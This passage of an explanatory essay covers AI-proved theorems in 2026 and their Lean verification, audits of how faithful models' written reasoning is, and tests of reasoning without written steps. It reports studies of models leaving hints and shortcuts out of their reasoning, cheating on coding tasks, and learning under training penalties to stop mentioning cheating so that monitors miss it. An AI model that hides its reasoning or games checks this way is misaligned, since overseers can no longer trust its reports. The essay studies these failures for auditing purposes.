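For the third question, people use a program called `comparator`, which checks whether the theorem in the code matches a trusted copy of the statement. This would reveal if an author had quietly redefined a term to make the theorem easy to prove.

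The last question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models proved good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026) describes the response in *Riemann con leche*. Programmers can export a proof and run it through several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner also built a checker called `con-leche`, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

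If the answers to all four questions are satisfactory, the theorem is proved, but a paper accompanying the code may still be wrong. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. In that case, the Lean proof supports the theorem but not the paper's argument.

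### Theorems from 2026

An open problem has no published solution for a model to memorize, so proving a new theorem is good evidence of mathematical ability. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

OpenAI released the largest batch in October, with 722 manuscripts. Buzzard estimates that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of those had Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in the release and wrote that most came from a single prompt, according to Torres.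 This helps show how much human help the model had, but not what the model did after reading the prompt.

The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The school method takes about n³ operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to be 2, the answer a model would have given if it had merely repeated the prevailing opinion. It is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With the best possible method, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it in their own way. In November the company added an AI-generated proof that no method has a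 lower exponent, and formalized the value in Lean.

In the same week, two proofs appeared of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. These classes are analogues of P and NP, the classes in computer science's most famous open question. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs, both verified in Lean, within hours of each other. Both show that the permanent, a number calculated from a square table in much the same way as the better-known determinant, takes too long to compute as the table grows. Since the two companies used different models, the result did not depend on a peculiarity of one system.

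On December 4 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere can also be deformed into one smoothly, without creases. The model found "exotic" spheres that violate it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that Michael Freedman settled the four-dimensional version without smoothness in 1982 and Grigori Perelman settled the three-dimensional conjecture in 2002–2003.

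The release contains two arguments. Lean has checked one of them, which uses objects from physics called monopoles. According to a build report cited in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the central theorem. The other argument uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison and two colleagues invented. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that it followed a programme she had helped develop, but noted that it had no Lean proof and joked that it might be nonsense. One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture. Lean hasn't checked some of the broader claims in the six papers, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, as 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews.

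### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and it came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

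Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the code the same day. He reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the entire proof in 28 minutes. There was less risk than usual that the formal statement was wrong, because experts had added the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib and vetted it long before. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests.

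This took one day, while an expert had spent months on Masullo's 940-page human-written proof. Readers could follow Masullo's argument without being sure it was correct, whereas they could be sure Alpöge's was correct but couldn't follow it.

Alpöge also published more than most about how the proof came about. He had worked with Claude for months. By his account, he saw how two ideas could be combined in a simple setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for prime numbers, after which Claude moved ahead of him. He says, for example, that Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift about √X times for a sum over primes up to X. The finished proof uses this suggestion, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists chains of about √x theta lifts among the main tools. Alpöge's account makes it possible to divide some of the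 credit between him and the model, but it doesn't explain what led Claude to √X.

Anthropic had also published an earlier case, from August, in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function while trying. Anthropic says Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked them.

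### Correct but not understood

Some mathematicians find the new situation uncomfortable. Michael Peel of the Financial Times spoke to several of them in November 2026 for an article that ИноСМИ published in Russian as *Крик души ученых* (2026). Dong Ryul Kim, a young number theorist in London, had found that one of OpenAI's October proofs, about a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, removed some technical complications from his research. He was glad to have the result but didn't know whether anyone fully understood the proof, and he thought this put mathematicians in a strange position.

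His supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, called the Riemann proof in many respects a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. She also thinks mathematicians need to know why something is true, as well as knowing that it is true, according to Мамров's (2026) summary of the same article, *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ*.

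The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight, and they conclude that the AI proofs have not met this standard. Their view belongs to an old tradition. Bessis (2026) begins *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by the geometer William Thurston that mathematics produces understanding, and not theorems by themselves.

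Under their definition, whether the same 17 million lines count as a proof would depend on who had read them, so the code could become a proof years after Lean had verified it. It seems clearer to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved but that people don't yet understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede's main point still holds, because if the purpose of mathematics is understanding, much of the work remains.

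One reply is that human mathematics has the same problem. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, a mathematician says that a paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. De Toffoli and Duede themselves acknowledge that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. But each of those 20 authors can explain their part to a colleague, whereas some parts of the Riemann proof had no human author who could explain them.

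Another reply is that an answer without an explanation is better than none. Marcus du Sautoy of Oxford told a London audience that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for forty years, and that without that help he would have died not knowing the answer.

Terence Tao (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he ranked three AI-assisted results from a single day by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof came last.

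A result can move up this ranking. Within two days of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof in the language of classical number theory. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the guide as unfinished. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, and readers still have to rely on the Lean code for proofs of those statements. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on November 25. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson nevertheless expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

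### What a proof reveals about the model

A reader can understand a proof without knowing how someone found it. Suppose two students hand in the argument for the 31 pieces. One saw at once that the argument depended on crossings, and the other tried eleven approaches before finding the idea in a book. Their papers are identical and both get 7 points. Likewise, a valid proof establishes the theorem whether a model found it by insight, by search or by adapting a published argument.

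The usual publications don't fill this gap. A mathematical paper presents the finished argument and leaves out the failed attempts, and Lean code also breaks the argument into steps that suit a computer. Even the account OpenAI released of its model's thinking on the unit distance problem was a summary that experts had rewritten.

No model could have copied a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because there was none. To explain the new proof, Subbarao Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval would have to include retrieving many separate pieces and fitting them together correctly over millions of lines. That is possible, and the models clearly used existing work. Lasagna modules came from Morrison and her colleagues, and the Riemann proof draws on decades of work by number theorists. But human mathematicians also combine known tools, and if "retrieval"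 includes doing this well enough to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years, the word no longer describes much of a limitation. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, who criticise the AI companies but accept that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

New theorems are less informative about reliability. A list of solved problems leaves out those the same model failed to solve, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. When Adamczewski and Bloom chose their 68 Erdős problems in advance, GPT-6 Astra solved two. The amount of human help also varies, from one prompt for most of OpenAI's October results to months of expert guidance for the Riemann hypothesis.

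The organizers of First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, have tried to get more of this information. They required every AI company that wanted to take part in the second round to provide access and transparency, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

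## Audits of the reasoning that models write

A finished proof leaves out how its author found it, but a model's chain of thought may record some of the search, because the model writes it before the answer. To rely on the chain of thought, an auditor needs it to be both legible (a competent reader can follow it) and faithful (it reflects the computation that produced the answer), since text can have one property without the other.

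Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines whether weaker models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones, since developers may use cheap, weak models as monitors.

### Testing the working on Carmen's problem

The simplest audit is to read the text. Suppose a model writes 3 × 10 = 35 and 8 × 5 = 40, then gives the correct total, 70. The written numbers add up to 75, so either the model made two mistakes that cancelled out or the 70 came from somewhere else. Reading can expose a mismatch like this, but it can't show that text is unfaithful when the written steps look coherent.

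An auditor can also cut the working short and have the model answer from there. If the model still answers 70 after writing only 3 × 10 = 30, it didn't need the other lines, though it may use them when they are there. If the answer becomes wrong, the missing text was helping, though perhaps only by giving the network more forward passes.

The auditor learns more by inserting an error, changing the 30 to 35 and letting the model continue. If the model answers 75, it used the written number. If it answers 70, it could have ignored the text or noticed the mistake, so the auditor has to read what it wrote after the error. If the model writes that 3 × 10 is really 30, it corrected the error openly. If it goes straight to 70, the written 35 probably had no effect.

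Removing a line of a model's written reasoning shows whether that line mattered to the answer. Rewording the lines shows whether the model depended on their exact wording, as it would if they contained a hidden code. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, describe such edits as ways to measure how strongly an answer depends on the text. They also mention an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that many of these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other rather than whether they match its inner workings.

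The auditor might plant a hint by adding a note to Carmen's problem saying that the answer key gives 75. If the model then switches from 70 to 75 but its working never mentions the key, the working has left out the cause of the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports an experiment like this, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. The test can prove that working is incomplete, but it covers only the influences the auditor thought to plant.

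Arcuschin and colleagues found omissions without planting anything, by asking each question and its reverse. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it usually answered no, citing their hemispheres. It also usually answered no to the reverse question, but argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so an auditor has to compare them to see the problem. Across 4,834 such pairs, the researchers classed 13% as unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, but only two, or 0.04%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

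A model can easily copy a hint or favour "no" without writing anything down, because doing so takes very little computation, but long calculations are harder to do this way. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a Google DeepMind paper's finding that chains of thought are more faithful when a model needs them to complete the task. In one experiment, models had to solve a hard science question while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject. Two Gemini models couldn't fool the monitor checking their reasoning without help.

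OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a similarly encouraging result from 13 evaluations. For some of them, experts listed every valid route to a solution, such as the theorems that could solve a mathematics problem, and a monitor had to identify which route the model had taken. OpenAI found that monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers, and that longer chains made monitoring easier.

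OpenAI has since become less optimistic and expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write.

### Does garbled working do anything?

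Auditors face a different problem when a model's reasoning is garbled, because they can't tell what it means. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) measured how common this was in 14 models. GPT-4o scored each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text.

DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave a clear final response. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legibly. Harder questions also produced more garbled text.

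To test whether the garbled parts helped, Jose cut off each chain of thought where it fell below a threshold of legibility and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. If that is a relative fall, a model that had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would answer about 28 correctly. The result suggests that the removed text helped the models, but the garbled words may not have contained useful information, because the cut also removes any clear steps that come later and leaves the network with fewer forward passes.

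Jose discusses several explanations for the garbled text. It could be a hidden code that stores intermediate results. It could also be vestigial, meaning that the model learned to write it during training but no longer benefits from it, or it could be some other by-product of training.

Meaningless phrases in a model's reasoning are plausibly a by-product of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes ten useful lines and one meaningless phrase, then gets the right answer. Training that rewards only the answer makes the phrase more likely next time, along with the useful lines. The reward doesn't favour ordinary English, so the wording can drift. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The repeated word makes it seem unlikely that such phrases are an efficient private language.

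Some of the garbling that Jose measured came from how the model was hosted. Outsiders often run open-weight models such as R1 through hosting companies. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different host, using 100 difficult science questions with three answers to each. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original paper.

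R1 also answered better with the new host. Its share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original text had been most garbled. If the garbled text had been an efficient code, R1 should have done worse without it. A faulty setup that damaged both the wording and the answers fits these results better.

Jose has accepted that bad setups contaminated the results and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. But he points out that garbled reasoning could be better than none, even if clear reasoning would be better still. The re-run didn't test this. For now, there is no good reason to think that R1 needs garbled text to solve problems, and the 53% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that other models do.

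### Shortcuts in correct solutions

Clear text can also hide how a model got its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for this in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They tested six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of three developers, on 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. The number of correct answers ranged from 41 for Qwen 72B to 172 for DeepSeek-R1.

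The researchers were looking for plainly illogical steps that were presented as sound in the model's solutions. They kept only the solutions with correct answers. An AI judge identified the steps each written argument depended on, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

One problem is to find the positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² = 3.5. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the text contains no such examination.

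A proof takes only a few lines. When n is 3 or more, the equation forces b to be even, then a, then c. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, which can be halved again, and positive integers can't shrink forever. For n = 2, the same argument works with divisibility by 3. Claude's answer was right, but nothing it wrote ruled out n = 2, let alone every larger n.

The missing proof makes the argument invalid but not necessarily unfaithful, because a model could accurately record the bad reasoning it used. The researchers infer unfaithfulness because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 classified the same steps as clearly illogical when they judged their own solutions in a separate chat. If a model can recognise that one failed example proves nothing, that example probably isn't what led it to the answer. It may have recalled the result or found it likely. This inference is reasonable, though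 a model can also make a mistake while writing that it would detect while checking.

Other checks support the finding. When the models tried the affected problems again, they took a shortcut 65% of the time, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so the shortcuts were not random slips. Shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which the models could not have seen in training, and manual review confirmed 14 of the 17 flagged on that exam. Reasoning models took shortcuts less often than ordinary models, by about 17 percentage points.

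Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying one. An auditor who finds the gap after n = 2 knows that the solution is incomplete, but finding no gap would show only that the written argument holds up.

In 2025, OpenAI gave Epoch AI 29 raw chains of thought that o3-mini-high, a version of o3-mini set to reason at length, had written on FrontierMath problems. Fourteen mathematicians, rather than an AI judge, read them. The model had answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly.

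The mathematicians were impressed by the model's knowledge. In about two-thirds of the texts, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for finding relevant results, even when a problem's author had tried to disguise which results were needed. One called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". It ran quick experiments, spotted a pattern and moved on. In one case, it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing". It happened in a substantial minority of the correct solutions.

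About 75% of the texts (about 22 of 29) contained hallucinations, such as misremembered terms and formulas. Only 16 answers were wrong, so at least six or so of the correct answers came after a hallucination. In those cases, the model may have noticed the false statement or never relied on it. The readers couldn't tell by reading alone, and Epoch AI says it didn't make faithfulness a priority.

Unlike Claude in the Putnam example, o3-mini often left its guesswork visible. Its text was rough, repetitive and sometimes wrong, but a mathematician could see where it had skipped a proof. The model is long out of date, but few outsiders have seen in such detail how a commercial model works on hard mathematics.

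### How a penalty can hide shortcuts

In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, because a penalty for taking them also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

By the end of the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor searching for those words would therefore have mistaken the drop for a great improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the accompanying safety report, adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.

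Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The model's written reasoning would have left out 11 of them at the start and 46 at the end, so auditors would have missed about four times as many.

Google had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The model in that run kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model in the affected run to stop discussing them. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

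A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer using the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and training rewards both equally. Suppose two models each base 30 of 100 solutions on an unproved pattern. The first writes that it did so in 27 of those solutions, and the second in 3. An auditor who counts these statements will think the second model is far more rigorous, and will miss 27 of its 30 gaps.

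OpenAI had seen the same effect in coding tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a monitor caught 95% of one kind of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. When the researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, some of the cheating continued but the model stopped writing about it. The essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* concludes that developers should never train on the evidence they use to catch misbehaviour.

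Even that rule may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple, artificial settings where researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. The model also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, which was not penalised. Training a model to present confident, polished proofs might similarly remove its doubts from the chain of thought. An auditor comparing two models therefore needs to know how developers trained them, and should look for gaps in the solutions as well as admissions in the reasoning.

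### What outsiders lose when they get only a summary

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold the raw chains of thought of their leading models. Their main stated reason is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the output of an existing one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large covert distillation campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, and warns that models trained this way have weaker safeguards.

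OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) reports that student models trained on the exact text of the reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than students trained on summaries. This result is a good argument for withholding the text from competitors, but it is also evidence that summaries leave out useful parts of the reasoning, which is what worries auditors.

All three companies give users a summary instead of the raw text. In June 2026, the blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* reported that Anthropic's customers needed an enterprise agreement to get the full text, and warned them not to promise an audit trail based on the summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature that comes with every reasoning step.

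OpenAI has also made its models' hidden reasoning harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Almost every test on Carmen's problem becomes harder or impossible under these rules. An auditor can't score the legibility of encrypted text, cut it after the first equation or change a 30 to a 35. The auditor can still plant a hint and see whether the answer changes to 75. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, the auditor can't tell whether the model left it out or the summariser did. A summariser could also turn "this works for small cases, so use it" into "the model derives a formula", which would remove the only sign that a proof was missing.

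Checks that OpenAI and Anthropic designed to stop distillation also block even indirect edits. For example, an auditor might want to change the number of Carmen's crosswords from 3 to 4 in an earlier message but keep the old reasoning, to see whether the next answer follows the edited question or the old reasoning. OpenAI's software prevents this by dropping the old reasoning if a user edits an earlier message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar check on models from Claude Fable 5.1 onwards. The check is on by default for accounts created since August 31, 2026.

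Asking a model to explain itself afterwards only partly makes up for not being able to read its original reasoning. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors learned more when they could read the chain of thought the model wrote while answering than when they saw only its reply, which is usually all that outsiders see.

O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden tokens and need them to notice when an automated process goes wrong. But there is a case for privacy besides preventing distillation. OpenAI argues that models write more openly when training treats the chain of thought as a private space and doesn't punish them for what they write there. If customers read every line, developers would have more reason to make the text presentable, and Google's accident shows what that kind of pressure can do. Independent auditors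 could still read private reasoning, as Epoch AI's mathematicians did with o3-mini's.

The restrictions also affect developers' own research. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies in 2025, it included only outside models whose full chains of thought were accessible: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the detailed outside evidence on faithfulness comes from older or open-weight models, and its percentages may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

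## Tests with written reasoning removed

An evaluator who can't read a model's chain of thought (CoT) can still measure its no-CoT accuracy, which is its score when it must answer immediately. The evaluator needs some control over how the model replies.

### Forcing an immediate answer

Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested 21 models without written reasoning in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Each prompt began with ten other problems, each followed only by its answer. The instructions asked for a number, with no words or reasoning. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply, so that the model's next token would begin the answer. Where a developer didn't allow this, Greenblatt put the word at the end of the question.

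If Carmen's problem came in this form, the model would see ten puzzles, each answered with only a number, then Carmen's puzzle and "Answer:". The obvious continuation is "70", and writing 3 × 10 = 30 first would break the pattern.

Hidden reasoning is harder to exclude. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt showed it 20 examples, wrote the start of its reply and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) acknowledges a small remaining risk that OpenRouter, the service that relayed the questions, may sometimes have failed to return the model's reasoning. With OpenAI's models, an evaluator can also check that the model used zero hidden tokens.

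A long answer gives a model slightly more than one forward pass. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which usually take several tokens. The network can use the earlier digits when it computes the later ones.

### Competition problems and random arithmetic

Greenblatt used two sets of problems. One contains 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. In one problem, the solver must count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the one after that has 3, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

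The other set contains 3,000 computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. One is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means "divide and round down". The innermost product is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, so the answer is 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. Only the first bracket can be worked out separately, and the other five operations must be done in order.

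Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems without writing out any reasoning, and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Greenblatt then lengthened the no-reasoning prompt without adding information, either by counting from 1 to 300 after the problem as filler tokens or by repeating the problem so that it appeared five times. Either change raised the score to 51%, a little over 50 extra problems, which is about an eighth of the improvement from written reasoning.

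With five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 gave the right answer for the octopus, but it couldn't count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. (There are eight.)

The table shows how filler and repeats affected six of the models. Some arithmetic runs used only 600 of the expressions.

| Model | Competition: problem once | Five copies | Filler to 300 | Arithmetic: problem once | Ten copies | Filler to 100 |
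|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53.7% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

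GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did no better with repeats or filler on either set, and Qwen3-235B benefited from repeats on the competition problems but not on arithmetic. Too much filler can lower scores, as when counting to 1,000 reduced GPT-4.1's arithmetic score from 15.8% to 11.0%.

Gemini 3 Pro had the strangest result. Ten copies of an expression raised its accuracy from 53% to 68%, while filler cut it to 32%. Scoring could explain much of the fall, because the test counts answers that include reasoning as wrong, and Greenblatt notes that Gemini returns reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler. The filler probably didn't make Gemini worse at arithmetic, since longer filler helped it on the competition problems.

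Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 improved because of the filler tokens themselves, rather than because the prompt promised extra space. When he promised filler but left it out, the model scored 45.8%, hardly above the original 45.2%. When he included the filler but deleted the explanation of it, the model scored 50.4%, and when he called the filler numbers distractors, it scored 51.1%. The content of the filler mattered little, since rows of dots and 300 words of dummy Latin worked about as well as counting.

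### How a network can use meaningless text

The numbers from 1 to 300 are unrelated to the question, but the network runs all its layers at each one. At each filler position, it can use the question to compute something and store the result in its activations. It can then use those activations at the position where it produces the answer. On Carmen's problem, a network could compute 30 at one filler position and 40 at another, then add them in a later layer.

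Filler tokens give the network more positions to compute in, but no more layers. Because the evaluator chooses them in advance, filler tokens can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, as a written "30" can.

A model's computation at each token can't use text that comes later, so filler should be useless if it comes before the question. A comment on Redwood Research's blog predicted this, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) confirmed it for the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

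One of their tasks used chains of equations. In a simplified example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79, which means computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. These gains are much larger than DeepSeek V3's in Greenblatt's tests, where neither filler nor repeats clearly helped it with arithmetic. Filler can help even with such sequential problems, as long as the network has enough layers for the steps. The intermediate values appeared in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, with or without filler.

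Brauer and colleagues could examine the internal workings of these models because the weights are public. At one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the position that gives the answer normally directs up to 16% of its attention to the question. With 100 dots between the question and the answer, it directed 3–4% to the question and 18% to the dots.

The researchers also looked up which tokens the activations at the filler positions most resembled. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80), the first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the two facts but failed to add them.

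Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used the information stored in the filler by moving it from one question to another. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and another asks the same about someone who died at 77 (77 + 93 = 170). If the model uses the age stored in the filler, replacing the first question's filler activations with the second's should push its answer towards 170. Across 500 such pairs, the second question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the filler held information that affected the answer, though the model evidently relied on other information too.

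Filler can improve a model's answers even when the model cannot use it to work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from receiving information from any earlier text, so those positions could not compute anything about the numbers. Filler still improved the model's multiplication when the prompt contained no examples. The researchers suggest that filler may also help by changing how the network distributes its attention or by moving the answer to a later position.

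The researchers also tried 17 kinds of filler. Some of the kinds that lowered scores the most when the prompt had no examples raised them the most when it had ten. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from about 90% to almost zero on multiplication because it wrote long answers instead of short ones. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect a failure to keep to the answer format more than weak mathematics.

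### Checking for memorised problems

A model can also answer at once because it remembers the problem. Greenblatt first considered three well-known sources: past AIME papers, the easier AMC contests that students take to qualify for the AIME, and a collection called MATH. Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of these problems without writing out any reasoning, and it did about as well on those it rated hard as on those it rated easy. If it had been working out the answers, it should have done worse on the hard ones. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of contamination and rejected all three sources.

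On the 907 problems Greenblatt chose instead, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose and varied little between contests of the same difficulty. This makes widespread memorisation unlikely, but there could still be some, because a model that had memorised a tenth of both the easy and the hard problems would also become less accurate as difficulty rose. Greenblatt's best guess is that most of the problems are in the training data, but probably without the answers next to them.

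Memorisation is much less of a concern with the arithmetic expressions, because a program generated them at random. There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven integers from −99 to 99, even before counting the choice of operations, so a model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of the possible expressions. Opus 4.5 still solved 46% of the test expressions immediately.

### The 50% time horizon

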